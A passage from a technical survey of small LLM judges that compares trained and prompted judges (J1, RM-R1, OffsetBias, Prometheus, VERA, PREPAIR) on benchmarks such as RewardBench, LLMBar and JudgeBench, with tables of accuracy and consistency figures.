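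| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | EvalPlanner-8B (DPO) | J1-8B (GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 46.1% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 74.7% | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| JudgeBench (strict) | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% |
| PPE, math | 62.9% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| PPE, academic knowledge | 56.3% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| PPE, graduate-level science | 51.4% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| PPE, code | 50.1% | 47.7% | 53.1% |
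| PPE, human preference | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% |

The largest gain, on hard chat, comes from the training data. That part of RewardBench consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, the training pairs use a similar trick, and DPO on the same pairs did slightly better than GRPO. The gains in math and academic knowledge probably come from reinforcement learning, since EvalPlanner barely improved on the untrained model there or did worse. J1 stayed close to chance on code and graduate-level science, so more training in reasoning seems to help little when the judge can't solve the problem itself.

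Smaller differences between versions of J1 may be due to chance. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1, because the usual formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues tried both, J1 scored 48.3% on a set of 205 pairs with rewards of 1 and 0, and 42.0% with rewards of 1 and −1. On JudgeBench, rewards of 1 and −1 scored 3 points higher. Unless their training departed from the usual formula, gaps of this size can arise by chance.

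One option for judging code is to let the judge run programs. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter judge to write code, execute it and revise its reasoning based on the result. The judge beat other reasoning judges by up to 7.7% in pairwise comparison, and one version learned to use code this way through reinforcement learning alone.

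RM-R1 shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the model it is trained from. Besides the version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chen, Li and colleagues trained a second from a math-specialized 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason at length. On RM-Bench, the second version scored 83.9% in math, against 67.0% for the first, but it scored lower in safety (85.3% against 92.6%) and slightly lower in chat. On RewardBench overall, the first version scored higher, 85.2% to 80.1%.

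A judge's accuracy can also come almost entirely from its base model. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested several judges in *JudgePanel* and found that JudgeLRM-7B scored slightly below plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of four benchmarks and less than one point above it on the fourth. In one comparison, *FairJudge*-8B, a judge from 2026, agreed with the labels 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

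### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A math problem has many possible answers, so a model that reaches the right one has usually reasoned correctly. A pairwise comparison has only two outcomes. Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right verdict and unsound reasoning does so half the time. For a judge with accuracy a, the share of right verdicts that rest on unsound reasoning is then

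(1 − a) / a

which is 43% at an accuracy of 70%. All of these attempts earn the full reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 44% of the correct verdicts from the DeepSeek-based RM-R1-7B came with flawed critiques. Some of these critiques were false, and others focused on trivial points and missed the main fault. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 26%. But Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report only 12% for the same Gemini model on data from the same source, so the figures depend heavily on who decides what counts as flawed.

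In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, and the other is cold. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but it does so because the list is easy to scan. A judge that learns to prefer lists will choose wrongly when the cold reply has the bullets.

To test whether reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B. One was rewarded whenever its verdict was right, and the other only if its reasoning also matched a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether a judge's reasoning matched the reference explanations on the test sets.

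| Judge | RewardBench 2, right verdict | RewardBench 2, right verdict and reasoning | HelpSteer3, right verdict | HelpSteer3, right verdict and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 82.7% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 39.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 89.2% | 66.1% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Rewarded for both | 89.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 87.8% | 70.9% | 72.5% | 47.2% |

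Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but only 3.7 of those points came with matching reasoning. RewardBench 2 is split into pairs here, so guessing gives 50%. The same training did not improve accuracy on HelpSteer3, which records human preferences, even though the training data included HelpSteer3 examples.

Lucky guesses can't explain why unsound reasoning was about as common among right verdicts at the higher accuracy on RewardBench 2. At 82.7% accuracy, the formula above predicts that 21% of right verdicts rest on unsound reasoning, close to the measured 24.6%. At 89.2%, it predicts 12%, but the measured share was 25.9%. The trained judge must have found the better answer some other way, either through a shortcut in the data or for a valid reason that the reference explanation didn't mention.

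The last row of the table shows that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model half the size with no judge training, did about as well as the best trained version on verdict and reasoning together. This is discouraging for anyone planning to train a judge.

A judge can also stop reasoning altogether. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better. When it was trained with reinforcement learning from the start, it ended up repeating the same three or four sentences before each prediction and still earned rewards. Versions first trained on written examples of reasoning mostly kept reasoning coherently, although one version's reasoning kept getting shorter as training went on.

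Wang, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini judged critiques more accurately when it compared them with a human critique. On 49 critiques that they had labeled as sound or flawed, it classified 49% correctly when it assessed them directly, and about 86% when it measured how well their main points overlapped with the human critique. Adding this overlap to the reward for correct verdicts made two small judges, with seven and eight billion parameters, more accurate than the verdict reward alone did. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a second model to predict the extra reward for pairs without one. *EnGRICH* (2026) likewise uses a small set of human critiques to supervise training on a larger set that has only labels. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead rates each piece of reasoning on whether it is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict, and uses the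 ratings to choose examples for SFT and DPO.

Rewarding only the reasoning doesn't work either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), whose best judge has 30 billion parameters, reports that without a reward for the verdict, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

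## Whether trained judges stay accurate on unfamiliar tests

Developers mostly report a trained judge's accuracy on test sets that resemble its training data. People who download the judge will give it other questions, answers from newer models and sometimes a different kind of task. Some trained judges stay accurate on such inputs, while others do worse than the model they were trained from.

### The case that a trained judge becomes a classifier

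Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argue that training a language model on a single judging task turns it into a classifier for that task, which relies on whatever patterns fit its training data and no longer responds to new instructions. They tested four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both.

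| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own scoring test but did badly at picking the better of two answers. The table shows its results when it scored each answer separately and the higher score won. When it compared the two answers directly, it got only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs right. JudgeLM and PandaLM instead did badly on the scoring test, where their correlations were weak.

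Accuracy fell much less when judges moved between two pairwise tests. JudgeLM-7B came within a point of PandaLM-7B on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J scored higher than both. The judges' accuracy seems to depend more on the format they were trained on than on the particular dataset.

The evidence that trained judges ignore instructions is mixed. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept their old output format and wrote no reasoning first. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But GPT-4 also lost 11 points on PandaLM's test when given examples, so this result is weak evidence about trained judges in particular. Prompts that asked specifically about factual errors or toxicity hardly changed the results of Auto-J and Prometheus. But on a safety comparison, a tailored prompt raised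 Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had stopped following instructions.

A better argument comes from an experiment with a much smaller model. Huang and colleagues trained three models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its output layer replaced so that it could only produce a label or a score. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, a text-classification model about 20 times smaller than Vicuna-7B.

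| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna-7B, classifying | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |

DeBERTa matched the 7B judge on three of the four tests. The exception was Auto-J's test, where many inputs were probably longer than DeBERTa's 512-token limit. A model that small contains little of the knowledge needed to tell whether an answer is true or a proof is sound, so a judge can apparently do well on these tests without it.

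The models also made many of the same mistakes. On JudgeLM's test, the verdicts of DeBERTa and the text-generating Vicuna matched each other with an F1 of 82.7, while their F1 against the labels was 68.3 and 71.8. If their errors had been independent, they would have matched each other less well than they matched the labels. Both probably learned the same quirks of the dataset. This result doesn't show whether the larger model can do more when those quirks are absent.

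On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, all four judges did much worse than chance. Averaged over the four subsets, JudgeLM-7B scored 31%, Auto-J 28%, PandaLM-7B 27% and the 7B version of Prometheus 25%. DeBERTa scored 40% and GPT-4 73%. Huang and colleagues don't give LLMBar scores for the judges' base models, but Llama-2-13B got only 36% in *REIFE* with no judge training, so much of the weakness may have been there before the judges were trained.

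Huang and colleagues still see a use for trained judges, as a cheap first stage before GPT-4. They measure a judge's uncertainty as the entropy of its output, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens, minus the entropy of the base model's output. They then send the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM-7B's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so the uncertainty measure accounts for around 3 of the 8 points gained. The method halves the cost of using GPT-4, but it doesn't help anyone who chose a small judge to keep data private.

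### OffsetBias and Prometheus 2 against their base models

Liu and colleagues did test two trained judges alongside their base models:

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.5% | 43.6% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| OffsetBias 8B, trained from it | 88.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.5% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, trained from it | 83.0% | 37.3% | 76.0% | 64.4% |

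OffsetBias improved on all four sets and gained 36 points on the adversarial set. Its average of 80.7% was slightly above Llama-3-70B's. Prometheus 2 8x7B, which is well over the size limit for a small judge, gained 2 or 3 points on the two easier sets but lost almost 22 on the adversarial set.

A second source supports both adversarial results. Park and colleagues report 76.3% for OffsetBias, but they weight the four subsets equally. Weighting every pair equally gives 79.8%, almost exactly the figure in *REIFE*. Park and colleagues also tested Prometheus 2 with its own prompts and got subset averages of 40.1% for the 8x7B version and 39.4% for the smaller 7B version. Its low score is therefore not only due to an unfamiliar prompt.

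OffsetBias had an advantage on LLMBar because its training pairs resemble the test in more than the trick they borrow from the GPTInst subset. Park and colleagues chose which biases to target partly by running judges on LLMBar and studying their errors. Both projects took some of their instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For its off-topic pairs, OffsetBias also follows LLMBar in taking the good answer from a weaker model or an existing reference and the bad answer from a stronger model. Both projects used ChatGPT or its GPT-3.5 model to filter out easy pairs.

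The gains follow this resemblance fairly closely. Adding the new pairs to existing preference data raised accuracy by 18 points on GPTInst, 17 on Neighbor and 14 on Manual, compared with training on the existing data alone. In Neighbor, the bad answer also replies to a different instruction, and Zeng and colleagues took inspiration from the other subsets when writing Manual. GPTOut gained only one point, although its bad answers are much like the deliberately flawed ones in OffsetBias. GPTOut has 47 pairs, which gives a confidence interval of about 14 points either way, so the result could hide a real gain.

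Two other results suggest that OffsetBias learned more than how to spot deliberately misleading answers. It gained 13 points on InstruSum, which wasn't designed to mislead judges. And more than half of its gain on the adversarial pairs came from ordinary preference data, before Park and colleagues added their own pairs.

Training a judge doesn't always make it favor polished answers more. The effect probably depends on whether the training data ever separates polish from quality. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the original Prometheus data, from the worst to the best, so that data has few examples of a well-written answer to the wrong question losing, while the OffsetBias training data has thousands.

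### Answers from newer models and questions not seen in training

Judges trained today will have to assess answers from next year's models. Singh and colleagues simulated this with older and newer groups of open models. On olympiad-style math problems, the older group (such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B) solved 17–26% and the newer group (such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B) solved 42–50%. They trained judges on 70,000 pairs of answers from one group or the other, with critiques from GPT-4o, and tested them on 2,500 pairs about new problems. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, both from the same model.

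The table gives strict accuracy, for which random guessing gives 25%, for the two small judges after training with the combined SFT and DPO loss:

| Judge | Trained on answers from | Tested on older models' answers | Tested on newer models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no training | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | older models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | newer models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | no training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
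| | older models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | newer models | 58.8% | 60.9% |

Judges trained on older answers lost about 3 points when they moved to newer ones, but the untrained models also lost 3 and 5 points, so the newer models' answers are apparently just harder to judge. Singh and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a failure to generalize. Comparing judges on the same test removes this difference in difficulty. On newer answers, Llama scored 4 points higher when trained on newer answers instead of older ones, and Ministral scored almost 8 points higher. Using an outdated judge therefore does reduce accuracy, but the loss is small compared with the gain from training. Even the outdated Llama judge was twice as accurate on newer answers as the untrained model.

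Updating the training data changed scores on older answers only slightly. The Llama judge lost one point and the Ministral judge gained two. The paper's raw scores don't support its claim that larger judges benefit more from an update. With DPO alone, the update added 4.4 points for a 24-billion-parameter judge, 4.3 for Ministral-8B and 7.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to continue training the old judge on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, making one pass over the data instead of the three used for a fresh judge. Llama's accuracy on newer answers rose from 33.9% to 37.2%, about halfway to the 40.9% of a judge trained afresh. Ministral stayed at 54.8%, while a fresh judge reached 59.2%. Continued training was clearly worse than starting again for these two judges, though Singh and colleagues describe it as a balanced compromise.

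The two trained judges also scored 5 to 6 points higher on new answers to problems from the training set than on answers to new problems. The difference was under 2 points for the untrained models, so the familiar problems weren't simply easier. The judges had probably memorized something about the solutions. A developer who tests a judge on problems from its training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones, even if the answers are new.

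On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the effects were in the same direction but mostly smaller. In all these tests the judge did the same task as in training, with the same prompt, so they did not measure the effect of the kind of format change that made Prometheus and JudgeLM fail.

### More consistent, but not necessarily more accurate

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six trained judges with their base models without using any labels. They took 650 questions with six answers each and had each judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. Their first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. A ranking is incoherent if, for example,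 the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

On the hard version of the test, all six answers came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and were close in quality:

| Judge | Verdict changes with order | Verdicts to change for a coherent ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 11.2 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | 49.0% | 7.7 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 75.7% | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 12.4 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 52.8% | 8.2 |
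| JudgeLRM-7B | 64.3% | 10.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 11.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 59.2% | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 44.0% | 6.6 |

Of the six trained judges, all but JudgeLRM-3B were more consistent than their base models, though even the most consistent changed its verdict on 44% of pairs. Feng and colleagues suspect that biases in JudgeLRM-3B's training data are the cause, and that a model this small overfits to them more easily.

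However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both measures. Feng and colleagues correctly point out that the second measure gives a minimum number of errors, since contradictory verdicts can't all be right. But when that minimum is zero, the judge can still be wrong about every pair.

They also report that less consistent models tend to make more errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between inconsistency and error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.9 on RewardBench 2. Those figures come from 13 general models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to do better on both measures. Training can make a model more accurate but less consistent. JudgeLRM-3B became less consistent than its base model, but its agreement with human labels rose by 9 points in its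 developers' own tests. Conversely, Park and colleagues found that Prometheus 2 7B gave the same verdict in both orders on 83% of pairs over three benchmarks, compared with 65% for Llama-3-8B. Prometheus was nevertheless less accurate on the adversarial pairs, where it often gave the same wrong verdict in both orders.

### VERA: learning most from doubtful verdicts

A judge can also keep learning after its release from new cases that people have checked, but it may forget what it could do before. In *VERA* ("verdict-conditioned reliability axis"), Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) try to limit this forgetting by estimating how reliable each verdict is and using the estimate to decide what to correct and what to rehearse.

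The estimate comes from the judge's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads a prompt. Let h be the activations at one chosen layer just before the judge gives its verdict. For each possible verdict c (A, B or tie), the researchers take cases with known labels and compute

v_c = mean of h when verdict c was right − mean of h when verdict c was wrong

This difference is a direction in activation space that points from wrong verdicts towards right ones. The score of a new verdict is the cosine similarity between h and v_c, so it is higher when the two vectors are more closely aligned. Each type of verdict needs its own direction because a judge may, for example, be right more often when it chooses A than when it declares a tie. A single direction could then partly measure which verdict the judge gave instead of whether it was right.

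Training proceeds in batches of newly labeled cases, and each batch goes through four steps:

1. The current judge gives its verdicts on the batch. Among cases with the same verdict, the researchers rank the scores from 0 (least reliable) to 1 (most reliable) and call this rank q.
2. They train the judge on the batch and on some saved older cases, with a loss described below.
3. They compute the directions again, since training has changed the activations, and average the new directions with the old ones.
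4. They convert each score into an estimated probability V that the verdict is right, and save the cases with the largest surprise |r − V| for later batches. Here r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

In step 4, a wrong verdict that looked 90% reliable and a right verdict that looked only 10% reliable both have a surprise of 0.9, and the judge will see both again.

The loss in step 2 has three parts:

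L = L_SFT + 0.5 × L_mistake + L_stay

L_SFT rewards the labeled verdict as usual. L_stay penalizes the judge for drifting away from its previous version, and is ten times weaker on new cases that the previous version got wrong. L_mistake applies only to those wrong cases. If p is the probability that the judge now gives to its earlier wrong verdict, the penalty is

−log(1 − p) × (1 + 4(1 − q)²)

apart from a scaling factor, and it is three times as large if the judge missed a tie. The mistake that looked least reliable gets up to five times the weight of the one that looked most reliable.

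### What VERA gained and lost

Xu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on the JudgeLM data. They then adapted it with VERA on five batches of votes from Chatbot Arena, 31,340 comparisons in all. For comparison, they trained another copy of the SFT judge on Arena preferences with DPO. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Test | After SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VERA |
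| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 56.1% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
| MT-Bench votes | 64.4% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| JudgeBench | 56.5% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 76.9% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 52.0% | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| RewardBench 2, math | 66.5% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 81.4% | 76.1% | 50.4% |

The first column is relevant to the claim that trained judges become classifiers. JudgeLM-7B learned from the same data and scored 31% on LLMBar-Adversarial in Huang and colleagues' test, 25 points below Qwen3-8B. Both figures weight the four subsets equally. The two judges give their verdicts in different forms, but most of the gap probably comes from JudgeLM-7B's base model, Vicuna-7B, which is two years older than Qwen3-8B. A better base model seems to keep more of its ability through the same narrow training. Xu and colleagues don't report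 Qwen3-8B's LLMBar score before SFT, so some of the later rise to 65.0% could be recovery of ability lost during SFT.

VERA's gain on LLMBar is the largest in the table except for the gain on focus, and the judge was not trained on pairs built like LLMBar's. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points, so the lead over DPO is probably real. There was no meaningful difference on JudgeBench.

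It is less clear that the reliability scores produced this result. VERA used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's, so the two are not closely matched. These tests also include no judge trained on the Arena votes with plain SFT, which would show how much the votes alone contribute. After SFT, the VERA score was no better at spotting errors than the judge's ordinary output probability. Given one right and one wrong verdict on MT-Bench, the VERA score ranked the right one higher 72.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the output probability.

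The researchers tested the method with individual parts removed on a private Amazon task, in which the judge has to flag critical cases. The later test set apparently has 99 critical cases, since every reported share found is a multiple of 1/99. The judge found 72 of them with the full method, 58 without the penalty on mistakes, 61 without the saved cases, and 67 without the updated directions. It found 69 when the saved cases were chosen at random instead of by surprise. Penalizing mistakes and rehearsing old cases therefore seem to matter, but the judge found only three more critical cases with this selection than with random choice, in a single training run.

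After adaptation, the judge's accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 fell by 31 points, from 81.4% to 50.4%. The average over all six subsets fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%, so anyone looking at the average alone would have missed the drop. Accuracy fell most on items where the correct choice is an answer that refuses the request. The judge did relatively well on these items before adaptation and relatively badly afterwards.

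Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on difficult ties may have caused the drop in safety accuracy. The votes may also be a cause, because people rarely vote for a chatbot that refuses their request. DPO on Arena preferences also lowered safety accuracy, by 5 points, which fits this explanation. On Auto-J's test set, the share of pairs that got the same verdict regardless of answer order fell from 89.9% to 85.8%, even as agreement with the labels rose by a point.

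To repair the judge, the researchers divided RewardBench 2 into 1,119 items for selection and 746 for testing. They computed reliability scores without safety cases and picked the 300 items with the largest surprise. These included 68.5% of the refusal items that the judge was getting wrong, compared with 28.1% for a random choice of 300. The researchers then paired each item's good answer with each of its three bad answers and trained the judge on the resulting 900 pairs for 24 steps.

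| Judge | Safety, 180 test items | MT-Bench votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| After training on 300 random items | 80.6% | 65.7% |
| After training on 300 items chosen by VERA | 86.9% | 65.2% |

Training on random RewardBench 2 items restored 31 points, so most of the recovery came from seeing any examples from that test. Such brief training was enough, which suggests that the judge still had the ability to recognize a good refusal but had stopped using it. VERA's selection added 6 points, but this gain comes from one training run and is within sampling error for 180 items if the two results are treated as separate samples.

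After the repair, the safety score of 86.9% is no longer a result on an unfamiliar test, because the 180 items, though new to the judge, come from the same benchmark as the repair data. Xu and colleagues give no LLMBar score for the repaired judge, so it is unclear whether the judge kept its gain from adaptation.

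## Prompting methods and reference answers

An evaluation protocol is the set of prompts and steps used to get a verdict from a model. Changing the protocol does not change the model's weights, so it requires no training data and works with any downloaded model. But many protocols require several calls to the model for each verdict.

### One answer pair under eight protocols

A pair from LLMBar-Natural shows how the main protocols differ. The instruction is to find the most common word in a text, which says that humans are created in God's image "from a spiritual perspective and from a physical perspective". Answer A lists "from", "a" and "perspective". Answer B claims that "humans" is the most common word and that it appears twice. Answer A is right, since each of its three words appears twice and "humans" appears only once. But B looks better because it is a full sentence, names a single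 word and gives a count.

Liu and colleagues published Llama-3-70B's output for this pair under several protocols. The model is far larger than the small judges this report covers, but its mistakes are easy to follow.

In the base protocol, the judge gives only a verdict. This uses only a few tokens, but the judge can't write out its work when counting words, and users can't see the basis for the verdict.

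With chain of thought, the judge writes a short explanation before choosing an answer. Llama-3-70B wrote that A lists words without saying which is the most common, while B names one word and its frequency, and it chose B without checking the count. Zeng and colleagues often saw this kind of error. On the adversarial pairs, judges tended to favor the polished answer even more strongly when they wrote out their reasoning, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. In a related protocol, the judge first lists the differences between the answers. Llama-3-70B failed with this method too, repeating B's false count as fact.

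To produce self-written criteria, the judge reads the instruction without the answers and writes up to three questions that a good answer should satisfy. It then uses these questions to compare the answers. A useful question here would be whether the answer names every word that occurs most often. A question about whether the answer names exactly one word would mislead the judge into choosing B.

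A self-written reference is the judge's own answer to the instruction, which it then uses as a guide. If the judge counts correctly, B's mistake becomes obvious, but if it also arrives at "humans", its reference supports the wrong answer. The prompt describes the reference as the work of "a strong AI assistant" even when a weak judge wrote it, which is unlikely to make the judge doubt it.

In another protocol, the judge writes a chain of thought for each order of the answers. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and decides between them. This does not help a judge that prefers B both times.

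PREPAIR, from *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), has the judge look for serious faults in each answer separately before comparing them. Using this method, Llama-3-70B criticized answer A for giving three words. It criticized answer B for adding a count nobody asked for and noted, in a garbled sentence, that "humans" was incorrect. It then chose A as closer to the truth, although it never established that A was completely right.

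In comparison by aspect, the judge compares the answers under fixed headings: text quality, richness of information, understanding of what the user wants, accuracy, and completeness in following the instruction. It can do this in a single response or in a separate call for each heading, followed by a final decision. B would probably win on text quality and richness, so the judge has to give accuracy more weight here.

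In a role-play debate, one model plays several characters in turn, and each character reads the earlier arguments. As a member of the public, Llama-3-70B chose B. As a critic, it pointed out that "humans" appears only once and chose A. As a scientist, it confirmed that each of A's three words appears twice. The debate is the only published output that gives the full reason why A is right. However, a persuasive but wrong argument could change a correct verdict in the same way.

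### Why PREPAIR separates the answers

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar-Adversarial. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the worse answer but still chose that answer. The researchers suspected that seeing both answers at once draws the judge's attention to surface qualities that are easy to compare.

To test this, they had judges write the same kind of individual analyses with both answers in view. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% on the adversarial pairs this way and 70.8% with PREPAIR, so hiding the other answer seems to improve accuracy beyond any effect of the extra writing. The total gain over a plain comparison is less certain because the paper gives two figures for Llama-3.1-8B's plain accuracy, 48.6% and 61.4%. The lower figure is more plausible, since Liu and colleagues measured 50.9% for the same model with the base protocol.

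PREPAIR takes three calls for a single verdict, but a user can store its analysis of each answer and reuse it in other comparisons. For example, twenty answers need only twenty analyses, no matter how many pairs the user compares.

### Averages over 25 open models

One pair can't rank the protocols. The debate handled the example best, yet it is near the bottom of the averages that Liu and colleagues reported in October 2024:

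| Protocol | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREPAIR | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Reference written by GPT-4o | 76.7% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Self-written criteria and reference | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| Vote over five protocols | 76.3% | 55.9% | 70.9% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| Self-written criteria | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
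| Self-written reference | 76.2% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Reconciling both orders | 75.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Base protocol | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Vote over nine chains of thought | 74.9% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Chain of thought | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Aspects, separate calls | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| List of differences | 71.2% | 49.5% | 69.2% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
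| Debate, one round | 68.0% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.4% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
| Aspects, single response | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |

Seven protocols beat the base protocol by a statistically significant margin, but none by more than 1.7 points. Most of the complex protocols did worse than the base, including every version of debate and of comparison by aspect. The averages cover models with 2 to 405 billion parameters, and weak and strong judges don't always benefit from the same protocol.

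PREPAIR ranked first because it gained 8.3 points on the adversarial pairs. It lost 2.2 points on InstruSum, a difference that is also statistically significant. The loss may occur because a weak model makes mistakes when it analyzes a summary of a long article, then relies on those mistakes in the comparison.

Comparing answers on each aspect in a separate call gave the best results on LLMBar-Natural and MT-Bench but nearly the worst on the adversarial pairs. Judging aspects such as text quality and richness of information rewards the qualities that make the worse adversarial answers attractive. It helps on ordinary answers, where good writing and correctness usually go together.

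Reconciling both orders made the judges far more consistent without making them much more accurate. Self-agreement, measured as Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.42 with chain of thought to 0.87, while accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Pairs on which the verdict changes with the order already earn half a point. If d is their share and r is the accuracy on them after the judge has reconciled its verdicts, then

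gain in accuracy = d × (r − ½)

An alpha of 0.42 corresponds to changed verdicts on about 29% of pairs if both verdicts are equally common. A gain of 1.2 points then means that the judges resolved about 54% of their own contradictions correctly (r), hardly better than chance. Debate instead lowered self-agreement to 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the base protocol.

The prompts of three popular benchmarks didn't beat the base protocol either. Averaged over the same 25 models, Arena-Hard's prompt scored 64.8%, WildBench's 64.0% and AlpacaEval's 59.4%. Arena-Hard's prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first and then consider creativity and missing information, among other things. These prompts are meant for ranking whole models, so the benchmarks can still be useful even if their prompts score low on single pairs.

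Zeng and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with GPT-4. On the adversarial pairs, self-written criteria raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 82.0%, a self-written reference raised it to 82.6%, and both together raised it to 82.8%. The base prompt's few lines of rules produced a larger gain than any of these, and they need no extra calls to the model.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

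The prompt with GPT-4o's reference in the table above only shows the reference next to the two answers. Shi and colleagues suspected that judges use a reference poorly without further guidance, and in February 2026 they published two prompts that include such guidance.

The first, RefEval, presents the reference as an example of a correct and effective response. The judge must check each answer's facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference successful and compare how closely each answer matches it. Content that goes beyond the reference counts against an answer. The prompt also calls for brevity unless the instruction requires an explanation. For the word-counting pair, a correct reference would list the three words, giving the judge an explicit reason to notice that B's "humans" isn't among them.

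With RefMatch, the second prompt, the judge decides only which answer is more similar to the reference. To keep the judge from just matching words, the prompt includes a rule that an answer with the wrong number of items does not match, even if it shares words with the reference. One adversarial pair shows why this rule is needed. The instruction is to name an animal commonly kept as a pet. The better answer names dogs, and the worse one names dogs, cats and fish. If the reference were "cats", only the worse answer would share a word with it, but the better answer would match it in naming one animal.

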